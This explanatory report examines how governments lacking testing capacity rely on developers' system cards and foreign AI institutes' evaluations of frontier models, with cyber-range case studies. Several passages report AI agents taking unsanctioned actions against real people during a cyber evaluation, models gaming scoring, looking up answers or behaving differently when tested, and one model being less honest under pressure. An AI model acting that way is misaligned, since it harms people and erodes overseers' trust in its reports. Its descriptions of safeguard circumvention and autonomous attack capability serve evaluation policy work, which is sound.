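# How states that cannot test frontier AI models use evaluations made abroad

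## What is reliance on foreign AI evaluations, and who depends on it?

Most countries import the AI they use, and their governments have to decide where it may be used and on what terms. One kind of evidence they can use is an evaluation, which is an empirical test of what an AI model or system can do, how it behaves, or how it fails. Few organisations can run the demanding tests on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Those that can are mainly the companies that build the models and government institutes in a small number of well-resourced countries. Other governments read the results. A relying state is one that uses an evaluation it did not produce and could not repeat.

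Suppose a hospital group in a lower-middle-income country wants to use an assistant that summarises patient records and suggests drug doses. The assistant runs on a frontier model that an American company trained and hosts. The country's health ministry has doctors, a procurement office and perhaps two people who have worked with language models. It also has the developer's system card (a published report on the model's capabilities, risks and safety tests) and a foreign institute's findings on how well the model carries out cyberattacks. Neither document covers drug doses, but the ministry still has to give the hospital group an answer.

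The ministry's decision involves two kinds of risk. Deployment risks arise when people use a system in a particular language, institution or population. For example, the assistant might misread a note in Kiswahili or recommend a drug that rural clinics do not stock. The ministry can study these risks itself through application testing, trying the finished product in the setting where staff will use it. Frontier risks come from the model's own capabilities, and include help with cyberattacks or biological weapons and loss of human control over the system. For these, the ministry has little choice but to rely on what others have found.

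Much larger countries are in a similar position. Two of the 257 AI models on sale in August 2026 were Indian, and American and Chinese models handled almost all of India's AI work, according to Business Today's *The Cheapest AI in the World Is Indian* (2026).

### What a frontier evaluation needs

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) lists the resources behind an evaluation: computing power, access to the model, test datasets, tools for running and scoring tests, and the funding and agreements that keep these available over time. The list should also include people. The tools are the easiest of these resources to borrow. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, released its testing framework, Inspect, as open-source software in 2024.

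Computing power matters even when the developer hosts the model, because the evaluator pays for every query and modern tests are long. In a cyber evaluation, a model may work as an agent through hundreds of steps and repeat the same task many times. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* summarises a finding that raising the limit on how much computing an agent can use changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. An evaluator on a tight budget may therefore get a wrong result, probably one that understates what the model can do. Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations Development Programme figure that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has adequate computing resources. Some useful evaluations are cheap, though. In one case Adan and colleagues describe, researchers in Barcelona tested an ultrasound model on scans from five African countries using a single consumer-grade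 graphics card. The African hospitals lacked the expertise and the authority to run the study.

Specialists are scarce, and governments compete for them with the companies whose models they test. UK AISI had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, about a year after its predecessor began work. Even there, GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes rigid promotion structures and security clearance rules that can exclude experts without a long history of UK residence. Teams that test dangerous capabilities also need engineers who can contain them. In 2026, UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

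Then there is access to the model, which comes in several forms:

- **Public interface.** The evaluator sends prompts through the same service that customers use and reads the replies. If the model refuses a question about growing a pathogen, the evaluator learns that the safeguards (the measures that make a model refuse or block harmful requests) caught that wording. Whether the model knew the answer remains open.
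- **Pre-release access.** The developer permits testing before it makes the model available to users. This gives the evaluator time more than depth: a problem can come to light while the developer can still fix it or delay the launch.
- **Safeguards removed.** The developer supplies a version that does not refuse. The evaluator can now measure the underlying capability, which is what counts if someone later finds a way round the safeguards.
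- **Internals.** The evaluator can inspect the model's trained parameters and the intermediate computations behind an answer, and so can look for causes as well as symptoms.

These forms of access combine in different ways. An evaluator might get an unreleased model with every safeguard switched on, or the full internals of a model that has been public for months. Access to internals is routine for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. For closed models, the developer decides which evaluators get access and what kind.

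So far developers have been selective about who gets access to their models. In October 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI reported voluntary collaborations with the British and American institutes on testing their safeguards, and Whittaker notes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that the developers had provided deep access to their systems. Adan and colleagues examined twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and found that none documented pre-release access or access to the internals of a proprietary model, and that the projects' evidence came after the developer had decided to release.

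A country's size does not guarantee it access to frontier AI. IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026) reported that in July 2026 India was negotiating with the United States for access to Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme. India wanted to use it to check the security of its own critical digital infrastructure rather than to evaluate the model, but the episode shows that access to an American company's programme can be a matter for talks between governments.

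### Reliance and recognition

Reliance means giving weight to another body's assessment while remaining responsible for one's own decision. Recognition goes further, because a state accepts another body's decision as sufficient and makes no new assessment.

The health ministry could use either recognition or reliance. Under recognition, it would adopt a rule that public hospitals may use any model a named foreign authority has approved. Hospitals could start using the assistant once it was approved, and the ministry would not need to review the evidence. Under reliance, the ministry would read the foreign institute's findings and might accept those on cyberattacks, since a model's skill at breaking into networks probably varies little between countries. It would then notice that nobody had tested drug doses or Kiswahili, order a trial in a few clinics, and make the decision itself. If the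 assistant later harmed a patient, the ministry could not defend itself by saying that a foreign institute had cleared it.

States can currently recognise very few foreign approvals of frontier models, because the best-known institutes do not issue them. A ministry that treats a published test from one of these institutes as a clearance is assuming an approval that the institute did not give. UK AISI describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. The listed tasks of its American counterpart include writing guidelines, making voluntary agreements with developers and running evaluations, but not clearing models for use.

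A ministry relies on a foreign evaluation in a meaningful sense only if some result in it could have changed the ministry's answer. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice that France's institute has published for evaluators who are short of time, computing power, access and expertise. The institute recommends settling at the start which decision the work will inform and which results would change the next step. This is sensible advice for people reading an evaluation too.

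### The institutes and their Network

An AI institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models or develops methods for testing them. The definition does not require "safety" in the name because the names keep changing.

The British institute began as a taskforce that the government set up in April 2023. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* reports that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, secured commitments from the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic to provide their models before release. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute and, in 2025, the AI Security Institute, whose remit UK AISI describes as more focused.

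The United States announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest change follows President Trump's campaign to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence". *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) discusses that campaign. Documents from before autumn 2026 use the older names, so a reader could easily mistake one institute for three.

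The American institute's remit is narrower than its new name suggests. According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the institute focuses its evaluations on demonstrable risks to national security, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The page also lists representing US interests abroad among the institute's duties.

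These two bodies and eight others make up the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). Governments agreed to create it at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, and it first met in San Francisco that November, which members count as its founding month. It was then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The members adopted the present name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when the UK also became Network Coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

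The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The July 2026 list was the same as the one for the first meeting. France belongs both in its own right and through the EU. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), from the think tank IAPS, recorded Germany and Italy as taking part only through the EU. Kenya is the only member from the Global South, a loose name for Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and the poorer parts of Asia and the Pacific.

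Much of the Network's work concerns how to measure AI models, and it does not license them. In February 2026 it published a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated tests. Its first full best-practice guidance followed that July and covers matters such as choosing benchmarks and making results comparable. Members have also published three joint testing exercises, the latest from July 2025. Members describe the Network's purpose differently. The British government cites shared scientific understanding and public trust, while NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) adds that American participation aims to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

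### Four positions

How much a state relies on others' evaluations depends on what it can do itself and whom it can ask. Most states fall into one of four positions, though the boundaries between them are blurred.

The United Kingdom is the clearest example of a state that tests models before release. UK AISI and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. A year later, UK AISI reported on a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. A British health ministry facing the hospital question could ask colleagues in its own government what they had seen. But the UK still depends on developers for access, which they give voluntarily and can withdraw.

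**Some members of the Network take part in joint tests without leading them.** Adan and colleagues found that Kenya has a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate but, on the public record, no dedicated computing power. They found no documented case of Kenya or Canada running the models itself in a joint test, so national income does not determine which members are in this group. Membership does give these governments contacts who know how the testers work. Capital FM Kenya's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) reports that Kenya is working with Australia, the UK and others on a declaration about cooperation on AI safety. Australia, which has also not led a joint exercise, signed an agreement with the UK in May 2026 to share insights on AI capabilities, and the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* mentions possible staff exchanges.

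Singapore falls between these two positions. It has led or co-led all three published joint exercises, but the first two used models that anyone could download, so they did not require access to unreleased models.

**States with an institute outside the Network.** India is the largest of these states, though it seems safest to treat its institute as still in formation. All Tech Is Human counts India in a second wave of countries with institutes, alongside Brazil and Israel, and none of the three appears on the Network's July 2026 list. In February 2026, however, the Takshashila Institution's *State of AI Governance 2025* (2026) described efforts to establish the Indian institute as still "ongoing". As late as October, the Hindustan Times opinion piece *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) argued that the country still needed one. Indian officials can read everything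 the Network publishes, but they don't take part when members agree on methods.

**States with no AI institute.** The ministry in the opening example is in this group if its government has nobody whose job is to test advanced models or work on methods for testing them. Eswatini is one such state. In October 2026 it launched an AI standards centre, which is meant to reduce reliance on outside assessments, according to Omelo, in *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*. The centre also aims to improve consumer protection and encourage African companies to use AI responsibly, but these goals have more to do with products and their users than with frontier capabilities. Eswatini still has to look abroad for evidence on whether a new model can help someone build a weapon.

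## How far can a government rely on a developer's system card?

For most models that a health ministry might consider, the developer's system card is the only detailed safety evidence available. Anyone can download it for free, and it is normally published on the same day as the model. Government institutes have published tests of only a small fraction of the models on sale. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) observes that people choosing a model commonly use the results its developer reports, partly because this takes no computing power.

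A good system card is a fairly trustworthy record of which tests the developer ran and how the model scored. It is weaker evidence that the model is safe, because the developer chose the tests, set the thresholds and decided what to publish.

### What four developers publish

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, runs to more than 200 pages. It covers help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, and the model's tendency to mislead people or evade oversight. For the biology section, Anthropic asked specialists to work through catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate the help they got. It also ran automated virology tests. Anthropic did most of the testing itself, and outside organisations did some.

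The ministry would also find a little on its own concerns. Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% on a general-knowledge test in 42 languages, including Yoruba and Chichewa. An average over that many languages can hide a poor score in one of them. If the model scored 34 points below the rest in a single language, the average would fall by less than one point. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 patient conversations with marking criteria written by experts, the model scored 66.7%, as marked by another Claude model. Neither score measures how often the assistant would suggest a wrong dose.

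OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Before the launch, OpenAI said only a group of testers would initially have access to the most advanced cyber capabilities, so an ordinary customer would have less cyber capability than the rating describes.

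Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) is meant to give essential information, while the company publishes full results in separate safety reports. An official who read only the card might conclude that Google had tested less than it had. The separate reports also contain important caveats. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind calls its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios highly uncertain because there is so little historical data.

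Developers of Chinese open-weight models have reported less testing, at least on weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what seven developers had reported by July 2025. It counted more than ten biological and chemical evaluations for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and none for DeepSeek R1, then a leading Chinese open-weight model. Such a gap matters because people who download a model can train its refusals away, and the developer can't tighten the safeguards on copies it no longer controls.

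### Reading a card step by step

The ministry first needs to find out which version the developer tested. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same trained model with different safeguards. The general public gets Fable, and vetted organisations can get Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the November releases. A hospital assistant would almost certainly run on Fable, yet most of the dangerous-capability results are for Mythos.

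Training also produces intermediate versions of a model, called snapshots. In the card's summary of risk findings, Anthropic states that all the evaluations in the section used the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1. Two pages later, it explains that several biology scores came from an earlier snapshot that had not been trained to refuse, because refusals would have hidden what the model knew. Anthropic considers these results still relevant but says the difference modestly lowers its confidence. An official who read only the summary would wrongly believe that all the scores came from the final snapshot.

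Anthropic ran its cyber tests on Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off. In Fable 5.1, a filter screens requests and, on most interfaces, sends those it flags as cyber-related to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The published scores therefore show what an attacker could get by defeating the filter, or what a vetted user can get legitimately, rather than what hospital staff would see. Anthropic's case for releasing Fable to everyone depends heavily on the filter, which the company judges extremely difficult, though not impossible, to get around.

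Developers can change a model's filters after release. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026, about two months after launching the model, Anthropic reduced its biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too many harmless requests. Virology and toxicology stayed blocked. The change may well have been sensible, but a ministry relying on its June copy of the system card would have had outdated information about the product.

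Developers also revise system cards after publishing them. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and two days later corrected several figures that named the wrong configuration of the model. OpenAI (2026) added results from updated alignment tests to the Astra card in late September, and then an appendix on always-on agents built on the model. It helps if a government records the date of the card it read and checks the change log before renewing a contract.

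The reader then has to judge how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, because a low score alone doesn't reveal whether the model was weak or the test was half-hearted. The Fable 5.1 card gives enough detail for a reader to see that the testers made a serious effort. In one cyber test, Anthropic gave the model up to 300 turns and five attempts at each of 41 known vulnerabilities in the software that runs web code inside the Chrome browser. In a second version, a program told the model to keep trying whenever it gave up early. In a biology test, the model got eight attempts at designing RNA sequences, which Anthropic compared with the work of 57 skilled people. Even so, Anthropic writes that getting the most scientific help out of a model is difficult and error-prone even for experienced researchers. If so, a determined group might get more out of the model than the testers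 did.

Thresholds are harder to assess. Anthropic uses two for biological and chemical weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic harm, and the higher one if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable, and 0.58 on a virology exam where experts averaged 0.221. It did poorly on another test, of getting dangerous DNA orders past commercial screening. Anthropic treats the model as having crossed the lower threshold.

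The decision that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the higher threshold rested mostly on expert opinion. Reviewers found that the model made over-optimistic plans and rarely had new ideas, and no expert rated it level with a world-leading specialist. These grounds are reasonable but difficult to check from outside. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews each new card at length, accepted Anthropic's similar decision for the next version. He still complained that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have led it to decide otherwise, and he called the wider process a matter of "vibes" (Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). This objection matters to a relying state even if it trusts the company, because if nobody can name a result that would have changed the decision, the test scores influenced it less than they seem to have.

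Companies also define their thresholds differently. Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two cyber tiers because the higher tier requires complete, autonomous operations with new kinds of attack. OpenAI defines "Critical" in its own way, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets another group of capability levels. A ministry can't tell from the labels "Critical" and "Tier 1" which model is more dangerous. The definitions also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a companion document from August, has sections on updated thresholds for novel weapons and for automated AI research.

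Finally, the reader should look for what the developer left out. Anthropic acknowledges that the public version of the risk report omits many of its measurements of how much AI is speeding up its own research. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models and contributed findings to the card, also drew on a source it could not disclose. Some secrecy is justified, since a full account of the weapons tests could help someone build a weapon. But a foreign official cannot check whether a particular omission protects the public or the company.

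### How complete are developers' reports?

Between July and October 2025, Reuel and colleagues collected 186 reports that developers had published with new models and 248 later sources, most of them by outside researchers. They scored each from 0 (no evaluation reported) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result) on seven topics, including bias, privacy and unequal performance across groups of people. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

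The gap is real but probably smaller than it looks from those two numbers. The team found outside studies by searching for work on the seven topics, but it counted developers' reports even if they left out most of those topics. The scores also measure how much a source discloses, so a detailed account of a bad test could get a 3. Still, a score below 1 means that a typical developer's report mentioned a given topic vaguely or not at all.

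The developers with the most to report on weapons did not score highest on social impacts. In the release-time reports that Reuel and colleagues scored, Anthropic averaged 0.51, below DeepSeek at 0.77 and Google at 1.30. The study left out biosecurity and similar tests, so it and the Future of Life Institute's comparison cover different parts of a system card. A ministry that takes a long weapons section as a sign of general thoroughness could be badly wrong about the part it needs for hospitals. Anthropic averaged 0.67 on unequal performance between patient groups, the topic closest to the ministry's decision.

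The study found that developers had become less forthcoming about some topics, particularly bias and environmental impact. The quarterly average across all topics fell from 1.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025, then recovered to 0.66. Some of those quarters include only a handful of models, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 indicators, from training data to the effects of a model after release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the index also changed its indicators and added companies, which may explain some of the fall. The index is a poor guide to how well a company tests for danger, because it covers risk evaluations only in broad terms.

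Developers have also decided for themselves whether and when to publish. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card, although it had promised at the Seoul summit a year earlier to disclose models' capabilities and limitations. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had called the card "forthcoming" but had still not published it a week later. OpenAI issued no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model, according to Fortune. Both cases date from spring 2025, before California passed its disclosure law and before the EU's duties on developers of general-purpose models took effect.

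### The conflict of interest

A developer that reports a serious danger may have to delay a product it has spent heavily on. It can avoid that delay without lying if it skips a test, gives up on one early or describes the result briefly. Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One, at a for-profit company, said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another thought companies had stopped reporting their environmental impact because they did not want to look bad. Ten anonymous interviews can't establish how common these practices are.

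The best reason to rely on a system card is that nobody else knows the model as well as its developer. The developer has every snapshot, the version without refusals and months of experience from its own staff. Outside testers depend on this knowledge. Anthropic gave METR ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1, and METR based its assessment mainly on what the company supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with a member of staff. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, which fits Anthropic's own view, but said it was not verifying compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. An outside assessment in a system card therefore gives a government some assurance, but much less than an audit would.

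Developers do publish findings that reflect badly on their models. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its recent models, and that it more often gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests. It had also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". A government can give results like these more weight than reassuring ones, because the company had reasons to leave them out. This applies less to reports of dangerous capabilities, because claiming that a model is better at hacking than any other also advertises the model.

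### What the law makes developers disclose

Developers face penalties for some false statements. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53 and signed in September 2025, forbids large frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that gives regulators misleading information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These rules make outright fabrication less likely, but they do much less about weak tests that developers report accurately.

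SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a report when they release a new frontier model. The report, which can be a system card, must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. The act leaves the choice of tests and thresholds largely to the company. It defines catastrophic risk by events such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident, or over $1 billion in damage. An AI assistant that misreads prescriptions in a few clinics would fall outside this definition.

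The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is a voluntary way of complying with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model that may pose systemic risk, including samples of the model's output from the tests. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce the risk. Anthropic uses a single framework to comply with both the code and the Californian act, and brings in outside testers under it. Its system card is therefore partly a product of laws that benefit its foreign readers, although most of them had no part in writing those laws.

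Foreign governments have no right to see what a developer leaves out of its system card. California's SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe the kind of material it removed and keep the full version for five years. The EU's AI Office must protect the confidential information it receives. A health ministry outside the EU can ask the company for the missing material, perhaps as a condition of a contract, and a large buyer is more likely to get it than a small one. If the card turns out to be misleading, only California's attorney general can bring a case under SB 53, so the ministry can't.

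Foreign governments know least about models that companies keep for their own use. Anthropic publishes a system card with each release, so a model that it never releases may not get one. The Fable 5.1 card mentions two models, identified only as Model 1 and Model 2, that the company has no plans to release. Anthropic discusses unreleased models, with redactions, in its August risk report. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers submit these summaries in confidence, and the office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to see them, so a foreign ministry is unlikely to read one.

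## What do foreign institutes' published tests show?

Government institutes have no product to sell, so their results don't have the commercial conflict of interest that weakens a developer's system card. But they publish much less than developers do, and they mostly report what a model did under particular laboratory conditions, so a ministry abroad has to work out what the results mean for its own hospitals.

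### What institutes publish and what they keep

A report on a single model is the easiest publication for a ministry to use, because it names the model, describes the test and gives the scores. Institutes also track trends across many models. UK AISI, for example, estimates how quickly models' cyber capabilities are growing. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that these capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months. Over a year, capabilities would grow almost threefold at the slower rate and almost sixfold at the faster one. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster rate, though it was unclear whether they had started a new trend or were a one-off jump.

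Other publications are for people who run tests. UK AISI's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot are software packages that include many public benchmarks, so a small team can rerun them without writing its own code. NIST has also published AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmarks.

Institutes have good reasons to hold some material back. If test questions become public, they can end up in the training data of later models, whose scores will overstate their abilities. A full account of a successful attack could also help someone repeat it. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records that Network members agreed evaluations should in principle be repeatable, but had not settled how much evaluators should share about worrying capabilities.

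Some results stay inside the host government for a long time. UK AISI measured the gap between open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks through most of 2025 but did not publish an analysis of it until July 2026. British officials could presumably have asked for the earlier figures, but a health ministry in another country would not have known they existed.

### Questions to ask about any report

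In July 2026 the Network published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a best-practice document for independent evaluators who run existing tests marked by software. It does not cover tests of safeguards or agents, or studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task. It also doesn't explain how to interpret results, which is the guidance that states relying on foreign tests most need. But readers can easily turn most of its advice to evaluators into questions to ask about a test, and the Network's earlier list of eight agreed principles adds some questions about reporting.

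- What was the test meant to measure? Evaluators should settle this before they start and state what they left out. A virology exam measures knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need to make a weapon.
- Which version of the model did they test, and were the safeguards on? The company that hosts the model matters too, because two hosts can offer the same model with noticeably different abilities.
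- Were the evaluators looking for the model's best performance or its ordinary performance? If they adjusted their prompts to get better answers, they should have done so on one set of questions and reported scores on another.
- How many attempts did the model get? Suppose it succeeds 30% of the time on every task. If the evaluator counts a task as solved when any of five attempts works, the expected score is about 83%, because the chance of five failures in a row is 0.7⁵, or 17%. The report should also give a margin of error.
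- Did anyone read the logs? Models sometimes look up the answers or exploit a flaw in the scoring. They may also behave differently when they notice that they are being tested, and they don't always mention that they have noticed.
- Who marked the answers? If another AI model did, people should have checked a sample of its marking.
- Is the test still hard enough? Once the best models all score close to 100%, it can't show which of them is more capable.
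- Do the test conditions resemble local ones? The Network's members agree that safeguards may work differently across languages and cultures.

An official who can't find the answer to one of these questions can write to the institute and ask.

### The December 2026 cyber test

UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated computer network built for testing attacks. The range, Zero Energy, represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It took five months to design, build and secure, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no weak route planted for models to find.

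GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on the UK's hardest cyber test, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports medians of 15.4 hours and $168 in model usage for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said his team had expected models to take much longer to beat the range.

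Twelve successes out of 12 is strong evidence, but it does not show that the model always succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row about one time in 20.

The conditions matter as much as the score. UK AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the other caveats:

- The network had automated protection on its machines, but no security team and no person or AI responding to alerts.
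- A setup error gave the models more access at the start than the designers had intended, and let them skip a stage of the attack.
- The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, and one standard Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines. It had no cloud services, no real users and none of the old equipment that builds up in most organisations.

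Most of these conditions made the attack easier, but UK AISI says a bigger budget, better supporting software or a person steering the model could have improved the results.

A ministry abroad can safely infer that an AI model can now break into a small network with reasonable security, without human help, for a few hundred dollars. A risk assessment that assumes such an attack needs a team of skilled people is out of date. The ministry can also put more trust in OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for both models, because UK AISI said the results support it. Government bodies rarely check a developer's threshold in public.

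Some of the caveats are less reassuring for a poor country than for a rich one. A large bank has staff who watch for intruders day and night, so it can fairly object that Zero Energy had none. But the test conditions were close to those of a public hospital that has no one to answer alerts at night and installs updates months late, at least in those respects. The hospital's older equipment probably makes it an easier target than Zero Energy, although UK AISI has not tested that.

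The ministry can't tell from the report how likely an attack on its hospitals is, or how long one would take. It also can't assume that a model would do as well against a network that relies on cloud services or has people defending it. The success rate might have been lower without the setup error.

The result also doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do with the product. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 still got through Astra's safeguards. OpenAI chose these tests and produced the figures itself.

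Other evaluators' results can help, even when they seem to disagree. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra in September, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that the model could be a meaningful risk to real systems but had not succeeded against fully hardened targets. Yet GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every attempt it finished on Zero Energy, which UK AISI also describes as hardened. The two organisations most likely mean different things by the word, so a ministry should compare their descriptions of the targets instead of relying on the label. Irregular's scores also show that a test that has become too easy can hide differences between models. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on its simulated network attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94%, but their results on Zero Energy were very different.

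Cost estimates are less certain than success rates. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, estimated that a full attack would use about 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). This would cost $5,000 to $10,000 on Claude Mythos Preview and about a fifth as much on other frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.8. UK AISI estimated that a run of the same length would cost roughly $85 on the slightly older Opus 4.6. The BIS figure for the other frontier models is more than ten times as high, probably because the two estimates make different assumptions about how providers charge for text that the model rereads. The $168 also covers only the use of the model, not what an attacker spends on getting into position to attack.

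### How governments used the April 2026 test

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published an evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview within days of Anthropic announcing the model on April 7, 2026. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73% of expert-level cyber tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16.

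That network was weakly defended, and UK AISI wrote that it could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended one. The success rate was also very uncertain because there were only ten attempts, with a standard calculation giving a range of about 7% to 65%. The model failed on a second range, which simulated industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary office computers in that range, so the test showed little about its skill with industrial systems such as those in power stations. A newer version of Mythos later completed both ranges.

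Singapore acted on this kind of evidence without being able to check it. On April 15 its Cyber Security Agency issued an advisory, which Baker McKenzie's *Singapore CSA advisory on risks associated with frontier AI models* (2026) summarises. The agency warned that frontier models could reportedly cut the time to find and exploit a software flaw from months to hours. It said it had seen no signs of such misuse and encouraged organisations to compare their security with a list of recommended measures.

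In early May the agency's chief executive, David Koh, wrote to the boards and chief executives of companies that run critical infrastructure. He told them that frontier AI had "materially shifted the cyber security baseline" and that they should not leave the matter to their IT departments, Computer Weekly reported. The letter also urged them to commission a board-level review, and the central bank met the heads of major financial institutions to discuss the threat (Oh, 2026, *MAS, bank CEOs convene over AI cyberthreats*). When members of parliament asked whether the government had access to Mythos, Tan Kiat How, a minister, said it had no direct access (The Online Citizen, 2026, *CSA orders critical infrastructure owners to review cybersecurity as AI threats escalate*).

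It is unclear how much the British test influenced Singapore. Press reports on the letter mention both UK AISI's findings and Anthropic's claim that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, and the agency might have acted on Anthropic's claim alone. Australia's use of the test is easier to document. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence agency, published a first notice on April 9, two days after Anthropic's announcement. On April 30 it published fuller advice, which cited UK AISI's work as the first independent assessment of Mythos and concluded that the gain in capability was real but limited. The independent test let ASD say more than it could have from Anthropic's announcement alone.

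Both governments used the evidence for a decision that did not need much certainty. A security review is worth doing even if Mythos is less capable than it appeared in the tests, and a needless review would waste only modest resources. A government that wanted to ban a model or disconnect hospitals from the internet would need much better evidence than three successes in ten attempts on a weakly defended network.

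A state without access can also check one public source against another. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* gathered all the public evidence its researchers could find on Mythos, including the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks but its launch had not led to a catastrophe. A ministry with two technical staff could do something similar in a few days for a model it was about to buy.

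### How soon open-weight models catch up

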